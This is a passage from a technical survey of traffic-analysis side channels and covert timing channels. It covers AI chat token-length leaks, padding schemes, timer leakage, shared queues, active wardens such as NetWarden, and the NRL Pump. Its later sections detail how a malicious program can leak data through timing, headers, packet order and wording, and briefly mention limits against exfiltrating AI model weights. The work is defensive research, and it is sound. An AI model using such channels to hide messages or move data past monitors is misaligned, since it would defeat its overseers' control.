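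Mike Perry, one of the developers, doubted that simple padding with low overhead would work. He thought Tor would need something closer to Basket, which would send dummy data whenever the connection had spare capacity and no real data was waiting. Yawning Angel (2015), another developer, who writes under a pseudonym, agreed that CS-BuFLO had solved some of BuFLO's problems but raised several objections:

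- **Bandwidth:** Basket had an "absolutely gargantuan" overhead unless the application told it when to stop padding.
- **Buffering:** The simple version of Basket stored too much data at the sender. A better version avoided this, but did not run on all operating systems.
- **Shared connections:** Tor sends several users' traffic over one connection between relays, which delivers everything in order. If one piece is late, everything behind it has to wait.
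- **Enforcement:** There was no good way to detect a relay that padded its traffic wrongly or not at all.

A contributor called Michael disputed most of this. He argued that a small buffer is enough if the application has to pause whenever the buffer is full, as TCP already requires. He also argued that dummy data would delay a shared connection no more than real data does, and that relays would not need to detect others that failed to pad, because each could smooth its own output whatever it received.

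Michael's answer on buffering is convincing for a single connection, but it does not solve the bandwidth problem. His proposal let the user's side end the padding early, which helps only if that side can detect that the page has finished loading. In Cai, Nithyanand and Johnson's tests, CS-BuFLO sent more than twice the original data even with such a signal.

Basket padded only the link between the user and the first relay, and that relay could tell the padding from real data. Perry wanted padding to reach the second relay in case an attacker controlled the first. He said a scheme like Basket would need Tor to control the flow of data from end to end, which it could not do at the time. He expected adaptive padding, which fills suspicious gaps without delaying real data, to work without end-to-end flow control.

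Tor does not seem to have adopted anything as strong as CS-BuFLO in the following years, since the Tik-Tok attack still identified nearly all page loads in ordinary Tor traffic in 2020. Adaptive padding is also much weaker than a fixed rate, and WTF-PAD, which uses it, barely hindered the best attacks.

### Random padding for AI chats

AI chat companies began to disguise their traffic after researchers at Ben-Gurion University showed that packet sizes could reveal a chatbot's answers. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* (2024) gives the example of an answer that begins with the tokens "Port" and "ug". The packets were 95 and 93 bytes long, so an observer who knew that each had 91 bytes of overhead could tell that the tokens had four and two letters. The researchers used a language model to guess sentences that fitted the token lengths. Under ideal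 conditions, they reconstructed 29% of responses and identified the topic of 55%. Cloudflare reproduced their examples but found that accuracy varied greatly with other prompts and models.

Cloudflare responded by adding a text field of random length to every message. Customers had to change nothing, because their software ignores the extra field. Cloudflare added the same padding to a service that relays responses from other AI providers, so it could protect users whose provider had done nothing.

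Random padding hides the length of a single token well, but not the overall pattern. Suppose a service adds between 0 and 36 random bytes to each of 300 tokens. The padding varies by about 11 bytes from one token to the next, far more than most words differ in length. But an observer can still count the tokens, and can estimate their average length to within about 0.6 letters because the random amounts average out. The padding also does not change when the packets leave.

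Whisper Leak (McDonald and Bar Or, Microsoft, 2025) tested this defence and two others. The main comparison used GPT-4o-mini because it was easy to attack and hard to protect. The scores show how well the attack recognised conversations about money laundering, on the same scale as before, where 100% is perfect.

| Measure | Score without it | Score with it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Leaves timing unchanged |
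| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Dummy packets at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The researchers measured random padding on live traffic from Microsoft's service and simulated dummy packets and token grouping with recordings from OpenAI's. Results for other models varied widely. Dummy packets cut the score of an attack that used only packet sizes from 90.0% to 72.1% for xAI's Grok 3 mini, but made no difference for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Grouping tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but not for GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers could not explain why.

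Evidence from real services on how well grouping tokens works is also mixed. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time, and in a projection with 10,000 innocent conversations for each target, nearly all of an attacker's alarms would have been false. Alibaba's Qwen models sent about four at a time and were still easy to attack. But of all 28 models, the attack scored lowest on Amazon's Nova Lite, which sent only about two at a time, so large groups cannot explain its resistance.

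McDonald and Bar Or seem optimistic in judging that random padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks. In their main experiment, the attack on the same GPT-4o-mini model on Microsoft's service scored 93.4% without padding, about the same as the padded score in the table. At that score, they projected that an attacker would still catch 5% of the target conversations with no false alarms. The two experiments used different sets of recordings, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a drop of less than five points is weak evidence that padding removes the risk.

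The researchers began notifying AI providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding similar to Cloudflare's. Some other providers declined to act, and several had not replied by November.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) examined attacks that identify which language model a person is using. Rewording the prompts cut the attacks' accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, which is still high. The study concludes that a defence has to shape sizes, timing, bursts and the progress of the response together, because the attacks combine them. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) finds that many existing defences act directly on only one feature of the traffic.

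A fixed schedule would cover them all, but McDonald and Bar Or prefer random dummy packets because these do not delay the text. For a chatbot, though, the delay could be very small. Suppose a service sends one 200-byte packet every 50 ms, with room for 100 characters of text. It could deliver 2,000 characters a second, much faster than anyone reads, and each token would wait an average of 25 ms. The stream would use 4 kB per second, about 1% of what Sabzi and colleagues' constant-rate shaper reserved for each video viewer. The service would have to start the schedule as soon as the question arrived, to hide how long the model took to begin its answer. It would also have to round up the length of each response, as Tamaraw does for web pages, because the end of the packets would otherwise reveal the answer's length.

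## What still leaks when packets leave on a fixed schedule?

A perfectly kept schedule reveals nothing about the real traffic behind it, but in practice shapers deviate from their schedules. Handling real data can delay the clock that releases the packets. The operator has to start and stop the schedule and may want to change its rate, which can also leak information. Other people's packets may share a queue with the real traffic and pick up delays that depend on it. All these leaks can occur even when the sender is honest.

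### How real packets disturb the timer

A shaper on an ordinary computer relies on a timer that interrupts the processor whenever a packet is due, for example every 10 ms. But the network card also interrupts the processor when a real packet arrives from the protected side. If a packet arrives just as the timer is due, the outgoing packet leaves slightly late. More real traffic causes more of these delays, so the timing of outgoing packets becomes slightly less regular.

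Fu, Graham and colleagues (2003), in *On Effectiveness of Link Padding for Statistical Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested how much packet timing reveals about the real traffic. They connected two gateways running a real-time version of Linux, and one sent 100 equal-sized packets per second to the other. The real traffic averaged either 10 or 40 packets per second, with equal probability. An observer who had trained on a copy of the system had to identify the real rate from the gaps between packets.

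The observer could identify the rate from either the variance of the gaps or their entropy, which measures how widely they scatter across a histogram. *Analytical and Empirical Analysis of Countermeasures to Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Fu, Graham and colleagues, 2003) reports that either measure worked almost every time with 1,000 gaps, or ten seconds of traffic. The average gap was 10 ms in both cases, so it didn't help the observer. Individual gaps differed from 10 ms by only hundredths of a millisecond.

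They also derived a formula for the observer's success. Let r be the variance of the gaps under heavy traffic divided by their variance under light traffic. With n gaps, an observer who uses the variance is right with a probability of about

1 − C/(n − 1), or 50% if that is higher

where

C = 1/(2(1 − ln r/(r − 1))²) + 1/(2(r ln r/(r − 1) − 1)²)

The table shows how long the observer would have to watch to be right 99% of the time, at 100 packets per second.

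| Variance under heavy traffic, compared with light | Gaps needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 870 | 9 seconds |
| 10% larger | 44,000 | 7 minutes |
| 1% larger | 4 million | 11 hours |

When r is close to 1, C is about 4/(r − 1)², so halving the difference in variance makes the attack take four times as long. The attack still works if the real traffic stays at one rate for long enough.

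### Hiding the error in noise

The variance of the gaps has three sources: any randomness in the schedule itself (σ²_T), delays in the network (σ²_net), and the timer error, which depends on whether real traffic is heavy (σ²_h) or light (σ²_l). So

r = (σ²_T + σ²_net + σ²_h) / (σ²_T + σ²_net + σ²_l)

Adding the same noise to the top and bottom brings r closer to 1, which makes the two rates harder to tell apart.

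The network adds some noise to packet timing, but this is not reliable protection. When Fu and colleagues sent other traffic through the same router, the observer was still correct about 70% of the time with the shared link 40% full. On the Texas A&M University campus network, the attack worked well for almost the whole day. Between Ohio State University and Texas A&M, the packets crossed 15 routers, and the observer was still correct more than 65% of the time in quiet periods, such as at 2 a.m. These results used samples of 1,000 gaps between packets, so an observer who collected more could do better. An observer who taps the link next to the sending gateway avoids most of the network noise.

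Fu and colleagues therefore recommend drawing each interval at random instead of always waiting 10 ms. In their first experiments, the intervals ranged from 1 to 19 ms, with an average of 10 ms and a standard deviation of 2 ms. The observer's success rate fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. In the later paper, they calculated that even with a standard deviation of 1 ms, the observer would need more than 10¹¹ gaps to be right 99% of the time. At 100 packets per second, collecting that many would take over 30 years.

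The extra delay is small. In the queueing model used earlier for constant-rate links, a standard deviation of 1 ms increases the average wait by 1%, and one of 2 ms increases it by 4%.

Random intervals still have to be unpredictable and vary in fine steps. If the shaper used only whole milliseconds, an observer could round each gap to the nearest millisecond and study the remainder, which would be mostly timer error. Fu and colleagues tested only the mean, variance and entropy, so their results do not rule out such an attack on a badly designed generator.

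Another remedy is to run the timer on separate hardware from the processor that handles real data. The switch-based shaper ditto, described earlier, sends packets from dedicated hardware, and the gaps between them looked the same at every load. The experiments with Linux gateways date from 2003, so their exact figures are a poor guide to current equipment, but the cause remains wherever one processor both receives real packets and runs the timer.

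### Starting, stopping and changing rate

Even if a shaper's timer is perfect, an observer can see when it starts and stops sending. If it can stop at any of N times and nothing else varies, the observer can see only N different traffic patterns, so the stopping time reveals at most log₂ N bits. BuFLO leaks information this way when a transfer runs past its minimum duration.

Suppose a shaper protects a nightly backup that takes up to eight hours. If the shaper can stop at the end of any minute, there are 480 possible stopping times, so the stopping time reveals at most 8.9 bits. Allowing it to stop only on the hour reduces this to eight possible times and at most 3 bits, but the shaper may have to send dummy packets for up to an extra hour. A variable starting time adds to the leak in the same way.

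The same method works for changes of rate. If the shaper chooses among k rates every T seconds, n choices can produce kⁿ different sequences. They reveal at most n × log₂ k bits in nT seconds, so the leak is at most

log₂(k)/T bits per second

A shaper that chooses among eight rates once an hour leaks at most 3 bits an hour, or about 0.0008 bits per second. Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second to protect a 64-bit key during an eight-hour session, so this shaper stays below it. If the same shaper could change its rate every 10 ms, it could leak up to 300 bits per second. The maximum depends on the number of rates and how often the shaper chooses, but not on which rates they are or how it picks one.

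In *Suppressing the Oblivious RAM Timing Channel*, Fletcher, Ren and colleagues used these bounds to design a secure processor. Oblivious RAM hides which memory addresses a program uses, but an observer can still see when the program uses memory. A single fixed rate of memory access removes this leak but wastes time and energy. Their processor instead chooses among four rates at most 16 times in a run, so its choices reveal at most 16 × log₂ 4 = 32 bits. A fixed rate needed 34% more power to match its speed.

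The time at which a program stops also leaks information. Fletcher and colleagues allowed for runs of up to 2⁶² processor cycles, about 150 years at one billion cycles per second, so the stopping time could reveal at most 62 bits. Rounding it up to the next multiple of 2³⁰ cycles, about one second, cuts this limit to 32 bits.

A leakage limit of 32 bits does not guarantee that a small secret stays hidden. Identifying which of 200 websites someone visited takes only 7.6 bits.

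A fixed rate can make the stopping time more revealing. Wei, Harris and colleagues simulated a program that analyses a map of American roads in *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels*. Using only the running time, an attacker's three best guesses included the correct input 67.8% of the time on an ordinary processor, and 95.4% of the time with oblivious RAM at a fixed rate. This is probably because slower memory stretches the differences between running times, much as BuFLO's slow schedule did with web pages.

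### Predictive mitigation

An operator often cannot choose a good schedule in advance. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) proposed a way to adjust the schedule while keeping the total leak below a chosen limit. The method treats the program as a black box and controls only when its outputs leave. It restricts the possible times because a single packet's timing can in principle carry an unbounded amount of information, as Zhang, Askarov and Myers point out in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*.

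A simple version works as follows:

1. The mitigator, the software or device that controls the outputs, predicts when each one will be ready. It bases the prediction only on information that is not secret.
2. If the output is ready early, the mitigator holds it and releases it exactly at the predicted time.
3. If the output is not ready in time, the prediction has failed. The mitigator doubles the interval between outputs and starts a new period, called an epoch.

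An observer who knows the rules can predict every release within an epoch, and so learns something new only from the times at which predictions fail. Doubling the interval prevents frequent failures.

Suppose the interval starts at q seconds and the program runs for T seconds. The first failure takes at least q seconds, the second at least another 2q, the third another 4q, and so on. A total of M failures therefore takes at least (2^M − 1) × q seconds. Since this cannot exceed T,

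M ≤ log₂(T/q + 1)

Each failure happens at one of at most T/q possible times, or not at all, which makes T/q + 1 possibilities. M failures then allow at most (T/q + 1)^M different recordings, so

total leak ≤ M × log₂(T/q + 1) ≤ (log₂(T/q + 1))²

With a starting interval of one second, at most 16 predictions can fail in a day, and the leak is at most 262 bits. A program that could choose each second whether to send something could leak 86,400 bits in a day. Over a year, the limit rises only to 598 bits, because each failure makes the next one take longer.

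This version slows programs down. After 16 failed predictions, a program would have to wait 18 hours between outputs. Askarov and colleagues describe a class of mitigators that trade performance against leakage in different ways.

A packet shaper can use the same principle, but it sends dummy packets when no data is ready. It could start at 1 Mb/s, check its queue every hour and double the rate if the queue is too long. It could stop after ten doublings, at about 1 Gb/s. Each doubling happens in one of the year's 8,760 hours or not at all, so a year's changes reveal at most 10 × log₂(8,761), or 131 bits. A shaper that chose freely among eight rates every hour could leak 26,280 bits. But the doubling shaper never slows down, so one busy day could leave it sending extra dummies for the rest of the year. The operator could reset the rate on dates fixed in advance, but each reset would allow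 more doublings and raise the limit on leakage.

Fletcher and colleagues also reduce the number of bits leaked by making each period between rate choices at least twice as long as the last. For a network link, the periods might last one hour, two hours, four hours and so on. A year would then contain only 14 choices, which would reveal at most 42 bits with eight rates to choose from. But the link could be stuck with an unsuitable rate for months.

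*Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015) raises two practical objections to predictive mitigation: the workload of a whole virtual machine is hard to predict, and the mitigator cannot distinguish sensitive timing variations from harmless ones, so it slows the program down in both cases.

Wei and colleagues found a more serious weakness when they used the method to hide how long Chrome took to load 200 websites. They rounded each loading time up to the next in a series of limits, each double the last. On average, this cut the share of visits in which the attacker's top three guesses included the correct site from 69.8% to 10.7%. For nearly 9% of the sites, however, the share was still above 90%.

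Sites were easier to identify when their loading times were close to one of the limits. Suppose the limits include 2, 4 and 8 seconds. A site that always takes about 3 seconds looks like every other site that takes between 2 and 4. A site that takes about 4 seconds sometimes finishes by the 4-second limit and sometimes has to wait until 8, and an attacker can identify it from this mixture over several visits. Wei and colleagues gave the attacker eight visits to compare. The limit on total leaked bits still holds, but it does not ensure that every user gets the same protection.

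### Queues shared with other traffic

Someone who cannot see the protected link may still share a queue with it, and users who share a queue delay each other's packets. *Mitigating Timing Side Channel in Shared Schedulers* (Kadloor, Kiyavash and Venkitasubramaniam, 2013) describes an attack on a home internet connection that uses this effect. The attacker pings the victim's router at regular intervals, sending small packets that the router answers automatically. The replies take longer when the victim is downloading, so their delays reveal the pattern of the victim's traffic.

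The amount of leakage depends on how the router shares the line between users. Kadloor and colleagues found that, of the methods they considered, serving packets in order of arrival gives the least privacy and assigning each user fixed time slots gives the most. With fixed slots, one user's delays don't depend on another's traffic. But a slot stays empty if its owner has nothing to send, which wastes capacity and adds delay, especially with many users.

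Most routers avoid this waste by sending a packet whenever one is waiting. Gong and Kiyavash (2014) proved in *Quantifying the Information Leakage in Timing Side Channels in Deterministic Work-Conserving Schedulers* that this always leaks information if the router also chooses the next packet by a fixed rule. If a user rarely sends packets, the attacker can learn at least half of the information in the user's sending pattern.

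Some scheduling rules let an attacker detect every packet the victim sends. Suppose the router always serves whoever has the longest queue, and the victim goes first in a tie. An attacker who keeps exactly one packet waiting gets served only when the victim's queue is empty, so each slot of delay means the router sent one of the victim's packets.

For a user who rarely sends, the best rule reserves alternate slots for each user but lends out any that would go unused. The attacker can't borrow a slot when the victim is using it, so the attacker can detect the packets the victim sends in its own slots, which reveals half of the pattern. A slot reveals nothing only if the router never lends it out.

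How much a shaper hides from other users depends on where the shared queue is. If the queue comes before the shaper, one user may detect another's real traffic, which is why Feghhi, Leith and Karzand shape each user's traffic separately. If it comes after, other users see only the delays caused by the steady stream, which reveal the stream's rate but not how much of it is real traffic.

That holds only if the later equipment treats real and dummy packets alike. A switch that recognised dummy packets and dropped them first during congestion would restore the leak. Unshaped traffic from the same protected site could also leak information if it shared the outgoing link, because it would disturb the spacing of the shaped packets.

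### Observers who interfere

Fu and colleagues' random intervals protect against an attacker who only observes traffic. In *Active Traffic Analysis Attacks and Countermeasures*, Fu, Graham and colleagues studied an attacker who pings the shaping gateway. Real traffic affects how quickly the gateway replies, so the attacker could infer the rate of real traffic from the reply times, even when the gateway sent its own packets at random intervals. Delaying the replies by random amounts made the attack much less effective. An outside attacker has no replies to time if the gateway ignores pings from outside.

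An observer on the link can also delay or drop packets and watch how the shaper responds. Applications resend lost data, but nothing resends a lost dummy packet. If the shaper keeps to a strict schedule, the resent data takes a slot that a dummy might otherwise have filled, so the observer sees no change. If the shaper instead sends the data immediately as an extra packet, the observer learns that the lost packet was real.

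An adaptive schedule gives an observer who can drop packets more ways to probe the traffic. Dropping a tenth of the packets for an hour forces applications to resend a lot of data if the link is busy, but very little if it is mostly carrying dummies. The resent data lengthens the queue, which may lead the shaper to raise its rate. If the shaper chooses among eight rates once an hour, its choices still reveal at most 3 bits an hour, whatever the observer does. But the observer can now use those bits to learn something specific, such as whether the link is busy.

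A tunnel that slows down after packet loss doesn't thereby reveal which packets are real if it reacts the same way to losing real and dummy packets, as NetShaper's tunnel does. An attacker who drops every packet can still stop the traffic, and the gateway should then close the connection rather than send real data over an unshaped one.

An observer may also get several chances to learn the same secret. Fletcher and colleagues consider a dishonest cloud provider who runs a program repeatedly on a customer's data. If each run can leak L bits, then N runs can leak up to N × L. They show that fixing the program, the data and all the settings does not make every run look the same, because the provider can slow down the shared memory by flooding it with requests. The processor may then choose other rates, which can reveal something new. In their solution, the processor deletes the encryption key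 when the session ends, so that nobody can run the data again. The operator of a network shaper likewise has to add up the bits leaked in all sessions that handle the same secret.

### Signals below the packets

A recording of packet sizes and times leaves out much of the physical signal. A fibre link may encode its bits as changes in the brightness of light. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) warn that the light's other properties, such as phase and polarisation, can carry extra information if nobody checks them. Timing can also vary too finely for ordinary network software to detect. In *PHY Covert Channels*, Lee, Wang and Weatherspoon (2014) controlled and read the spacing between packets with sub-microsecond precision.

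A shaper cannot remove such signals if the equipment that adds them comes after it. The last device before the outside world therefore has to recover each packet's bits and send them as new light, which does not carry over the old phase and polarisation. A device that only amplified the light would pass on the hidden variations with the data.

Cankaya and colleagues point out that a device does not remove timing signals if it forwards each packet as soon as it arrives, because an early packet still leaves early. The device has to store the packets and release them by its own clock, which must not follow small variations in the incoming signal. The timer error that Fu and colleagues measured can also occur here, so the release hardware should work independently of how much data arrives.

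The shaping device must be trustworthy, because a compromised transmitter could add a hidden signal. The device also cannot protect the link beyond it. Shah and Blaze, in *Covert Channels through External Interference*, jammed a wireless network for short intervals to send a message slowly through other people's traffic, even when that traffic was encrypted. Their jammer did not need to join the network or break into any of its machines. The jammer can send only information it already has, so it threatens a protected machine's secrets only if they reach it by another route.

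## Can shaping stop a sender who wants to leak?

A malicious program can aim for the worst-case leakage limits in the previous section, which an honest sender's accidental leaks rarely come near. If a shaper sets its rate according to the length of its queue, the program can control the rate by filling or emptying the queue. The program can also exploit the timer error that Fu and colleagues measured. If heavy traffic doubles the variance of the gaps between packets, a program that switches between heavy and light traffic can send about one bit every nine seconds.

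Some of the defences above depend on an honest sender. A malicious application could choose when to send BuFLO's end-of-page signal, or produce traffic streams that differ by far more than NetShaper's guarantee allows.

### Where the shaper has to run

A shaper needs to be separate from the machines it protects, because an attacker who compromised the machine it ran on could change its schedule or switch it off. *NetWarden* (Xing, Kang and Chen, 2020), a defence against covert channels, assumes that an attacker may control every layer of a server's software. It therefore runs in the switch that connects a rack of servers to the rest of the network, which it assumes the attacker does not control.

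The separate device also has to make the dummy packets itself. If the protected machine supplied them, a malicious program could withhold one at any time to leave a gap in the traffic. The device has to do the final encryption too, with keys the program cannot reach, because an accomplice who had the keys could tell real packets from dummies.

Finally, the device must fill every slot, even when a program tries to overload it. Xing and colleagues describe several such attacks on their own system, NetWarden. An attacker can fill its memory by never acknowledging data, or open connections until its table of 200,000 entries is full and ordinary users cannot connect. NetWarden limits how much each connection or address can use and shuts down connections that exceed the limit. A shaper with a full buffer should discard the excess data and keep sending on schedule.

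A program that can crash the shaper can leak data through the timing of the crash. If it can choose any second of the day, one crash conveys up to 16.4 bits. An automatic restart would let the program do this repeatedly, so it is safer for the link to stay closed until someone has investigated.

### What each accomplice can still learn

The program cannot leak anything to an accomplice who watches the link but lacks the decryption keys, as long as the shaper keeps to its schedule and writes the visible headers itself.

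An accomplice who receives the decrypted data can read the payload, which can carry up to 800,000 bits per second if the sender transmits a 1,000-byte packet every 10 ms. Choosing which slots to fill with real data adds at most 100 bits per second, so hiding the timing makes almost no difference to this accomplice. The gateway has to control how much real data leaves, who receives it and what it contains.

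A volume limit caps how much real data can leave. The gateway can enforce it because it makes the dummies itself and can count the real data separately. The link in the example sends 8.64 gigabytes a day, but the gateway could allow only one gigabyte of real data and fill the rest with dummies. Such limits have also been proposed to keep AI model weights from leaving a data centre.

Destination rules restrict traffic to approved recipients, so a program cannot contact its owner's server directly. They do not help if an approved recipient is dishonest or an attacker has broken into its systems.

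Content checks restrict what the program can send. The gateway has to read the data to apply them, so the protected machine's encrypted connections must end at the gateway. Suppose the gateway accepts only one message a minute, at a fixed moment, which must be either "job running" or "job failed". A missing message is a third possibility, so the program can convey at most log₂(3), or about 1.6, bits a minute. If the program could send the same messages in any 10 ms slot, it could convey far more through their timing.

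Prendergast recommends deciding at the design stage how little legitimate traffic a system needs and enforcing that limit. Slowing the link later is less attractive because it reduces legitimate and hidden traffic in about the same proportion.

### Channel by channel

The next table compares the main channels for the two accomplices. It assumes that the shaper keeps to its schedule.

| Channel | Accomplice on the link, without keys | Accomplice who receives the data | Further measure |
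|---|---|---|---|
| Packet size | The fixed size closes it | Can read the length of each real message | Standard message lengths |
| Gaps between packets | The fixed interval and dummies close it | Can see which slots hold real data | Fixed delivery times |
| Order across connections | Open, unless connections share a tunnel or take fixed turns | Can see the order of real messages | A fixed order |
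| Header fields | Open, unless the gateway writes the visible header | Can read every header the gateway forwards | An active warden |
| Choice of destination | Open, unless all traffic goes to one far gateway or each destination gets the same amount | Can see which of its addresses the program uses | A short list of approved recipients |
| Payload | Encryption closes it | Open, up to the full rate | A volume limit and content checks |

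Fixing packet size and interval closes only the first two channels, and only to an accomplice on the link. If ten connections each send one packet per round, a program can send them in any of 10!, or about 3.6 million, orders. Each round can therefore carry 21.8 bits, even though all the packets are the same size and evenly spaced. A program that can send each packet to any of 24 machines can also convey up to 4.6 bits per packet.

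In 1987, Girling described covert channels on local networks that use the choice of address, the length of a block of data and the time between blocks. Girling concluded that physical security might work better than encryption or complex countermeasures. Venkatraman and Newman-Wolfe partly disagreed in *Capacity Estimation and Auditability of Network Covert Channels*, because physical security may not be feasible on a wide-area network.

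They proposed a network-wide schedule made up of rounds. In each round, every machine sends one packet to every other machine in a fixed order, and the round ends with some idle slots. With 25 machines, a round contains 25 × 24 = 600 packets. Machines also forward packets for one another, so busy pairs can use slots that quiet pairs don't need. A machine with nothing to send or forward in its slot sends a dummy packet. The scheme hides who is communicating with whom, but it requires about four times the original traffic.

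If the number of idle slots never changes, an observer learns nothing from the schedule. Venkatraman and Newman-Wolfe also wanted the network to adapt to its load, so they allowed the number to change once a minute. They calculated the resulting leak from measurements at the University of Florida:

1. Under average load, a round has 814 slots, of which 214 are idle.
2. If traffic changes by up to 24%, the number of idle slots can be anything from 57 to 472, which makes 416 possibilities.
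3. A choice among 416 possibilities conveys 8.7 bits. They round this up to 9 bits a minute, or 0.15 bits per second.
4. If the number can change only in steps of 100, five possibilities remain. Rounded up, this gives 3 bits a minute, or 0.05 bits per second.

The calculation assumes that one malicious machine controls all the changes in load, which favours the attacker. The lower figure is within the US Defense Department's old guideline of 0.1 bits per second, but at that rate a program could still leak Gligor's 64-bit session key in 21 minutes.

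### Active wardens

A fixed schedule does not change the contents of packet headers. Changing them is the job of a warden, a term from a puzzle about two prisoners who plan an escape while a warden reads their letters. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) distinguishes passive wardens, which only monitor traffic, from active ones, which rewrite or retime packets to destroy hidden messages. A shaper is an active warden for packet sizes and timing.

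*Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk, Fisk and colleagues, 2003) examined how much hidden data a warden can remove. It introduced minimal requisite fidelity, which Los Alamos National Laboratory defines as a level of accuracy that is acceptable to users but destroys the hidden message. The laboratory's design routes all traffic through wardens that alter it to this level.

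This works best when published rules specify what each part of a message means. If a header field has no effect on delivery, for example, the warden can set it to zero without harming legitimate traffic. Fisk and colleagues therefore argue that a warden can eliminate some channels in network protocols with high assurance. Material such as a photograph has no such rules, so the warden can alter it only in ways viewers will not notice, which may not remove everything hidden in it.

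A program can also leak information through how it words text. If it can word an approved report in 1,024 equally acceptable ways, its choice conveys ten bits, and a content check that accepts all the wordings will not stop the leak.

### How NetWarden works

NetWarden applies these ideas on a programmable switch, at the full speed of the network. It treats header fields differently according to their function:

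- It overwrites fields that delivery does not need, such as reserved bits, with fixed or random values.
- TCP numbers the data in each connection from a starting number that the sender picks. NetWarden replaces this number with its own and shifts all the later numbers by the same amount, so the connection still works.
- Some fields vary for legitimate reasons. An acknowledgement tells the sender how much data has arrived, and the "receive window" tells it how much more the receiver can accept. NetWarden holds back acknowledgements that cover only part of the data and removes the finer detail from the window size.

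*NetWarden*, an earlier sketch of the system by Xing, Morrison and Chen, lowered suspicious acknowledgement numbers instead, which made senders transmit some data twice. Neither method works for random values that both ends need for encryption. A gateway can control those values only by helping to generate them.

NetWarden checks for covert timing channels in two stages. The switch counts the gaps between a connection's packets by length and compares the counts with those of normal traffic. If they differ noticeably, software runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. If the test indicates a covert channel, the software holds back that connection's packets and releases them in bursts on its own timer.

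Xing, Kang and Chen tested whether a program on a compromised server could leak a 2,048-bit encryption key. The table shows how much each header channel could carry:

| Channel | Without NetWarden | With NetWarden |
|---|---|---|
| Packet identification number | 16 bits per packet | 0 |
| TCP starting number | 32 bits per connection | 0 |
| Partial acknowledgements | 11 bits per packet | 0 |
| Receive window | 16 bits per packet | 2 bits per packet |

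The remaining two bits per packet are a serious leak. At that rate the whole key fits into 1,024 packets, which a busy server can send in less than a second. A warden could remove more detail from the window size, but this would make it harder for the two ends to match their speeds.

NetWarden did better against timing channels. Without it, an accomplice near the server could read more than 80% of the bits correctly when the program shifted packets by over 20 microseconds, and nearly all of them when the shift was over 400 microseconds. With NetWarden running, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing.

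The switch added at most 101 nanoseconds of delay and kept each 100 Gb/s port at almost full speed. The software was slower and could hold back only 4.5 Gb/s of suspicious traffic before it lost packets. Xing and colleagues blame the packet-capture tool, since the software used less than a sixth of the available processor cores.

Holding packets back normally slows a TCP connection, because the sender waits longer for acknowledgements. In one long transfer, these delays reduced the sending rate by 25%, and shrinking the receive window reduced it by 40%. NetWarden avoids most of this loss by acknowledging data on the receiver's behalf, raising some window sizes again and storing the data until the receiver confirms it. Average transfer times then rose by less than 0.5%, compared with 9.8% and 28.4% for the same countermeasures without these steps.

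NetWarden therefore adds much less overhead than sending at a constant rate, but it protects less. It sends no dummies, so an observer can still see how much data leaves and when a connection is idle. It retimes packets only after a detector raises an alarm, and Xing and colleagues leave payload leaks out of scope. A gateway could combine the two methods by cleaning the headers as NetWarden does and then sending everything through a shaped tunnel.

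### Retiming packets without a schedule

Other wardens alter packet timing without sending at a constant rate. *Delay Normalization Technique to Disrupt Covert Timing Channels Using Active Warden* (Uttarwar and Dakhane, 2025) presents a framework for evaluating covert timing channels and reports that an active warden effectively prevented them in experiments. Kogos and Sokolov, in *Methods of IPD normalization to counteract IP timing covert channels*, also normalise the gaps between packets, and they do so before any leak has occurred because they consider waiting for a detector potentially unsafe.

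In *A Technique to Limit Packet Length Covert Channels*, Epishkina and Kogos apply a similar approach to packet sizes. Their method adds random padding to packets, and the operator sets the amount according to how much leakage is acceptable. This can use less bandwidth than making every packet the same size, but the covert channel retains some capacity.

Random changes are hard to rely on because a program can adapt to them. Prendergast notes that even after random delays, the gaps between packets still cluster around the values the program chose, so an accomplice may recover some information by statistical analysis. The defender knows how much noise the warden adds and can therefore calculate an upper limit on the leak, but the limit is not zero.

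The random dummy packets in Prendergast's tests worked less well against short messages than long ones. An eight-bit message took only about 12 ms to send, so the warden had to add dummies often enough for at least one to fall within that time. Such a short message can still be valuable if it answers eight yes-or-no questions.

### Acknowledgements and the NRL Pump

A machine that only downloads data can also leak, because reliable protocols such as TCP require it to send acknowledgements of what arrives. A malicious program on that machine can vary when it acknowledges data, and an accomplice who supplies the data can measure the delays. Dummy packets do not hide these delays because the accomplice is a legitimate party to the connection and can recognise real acknowledgements.

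One remedy is to place a gateway between the two machines. The gateway stores incoming data, acknowledges it immediately and passes it on when the protected machine is ready. Until the gateway's buffer is full, the timing of its acknowledgements doesn't depend on the protected machine. After that, the gateway can accept more data only when the protected machine takes some, so a program on that machine can control the timing again by working slowly.

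Kang and Moskowitz designed the Pump at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) to limit this leak. Venkatraman and Newman-Wolfe describe it as a buffer that acknowledges data at random times. It works as follows:

1. The Pump stores each message from the outside machine and passes it to the protected one.
2. It keeps a moving average of how long the protected machine takes to respond.
3. It waits for a random time before it acknowledges each message to the outside machine. The random times follow an exponential distribution, with many short waits and a few long ones, and their mean equals the moving average.

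The outside machine therefore slows down when the protected machine is busy, which keeps the buffer from filling. But a single acknowledgement reveals very little about when the protected machine responded.

Suppose a program can make the protected machine respond in either 10 or 20 ms. Over a direct connection without noise, an accomplice could tell which it was from a single acknowledgement. With the Pump, the accomplice would need about 45 acknowledgements to be 99% sure, and the program would first have to hold the new response time long enough to shift the moving average. The Pump reduces the leak considerably but does not eliminate it. A later version, the quantised pump, has a proven upper limit on the leak and performs as well as the original.

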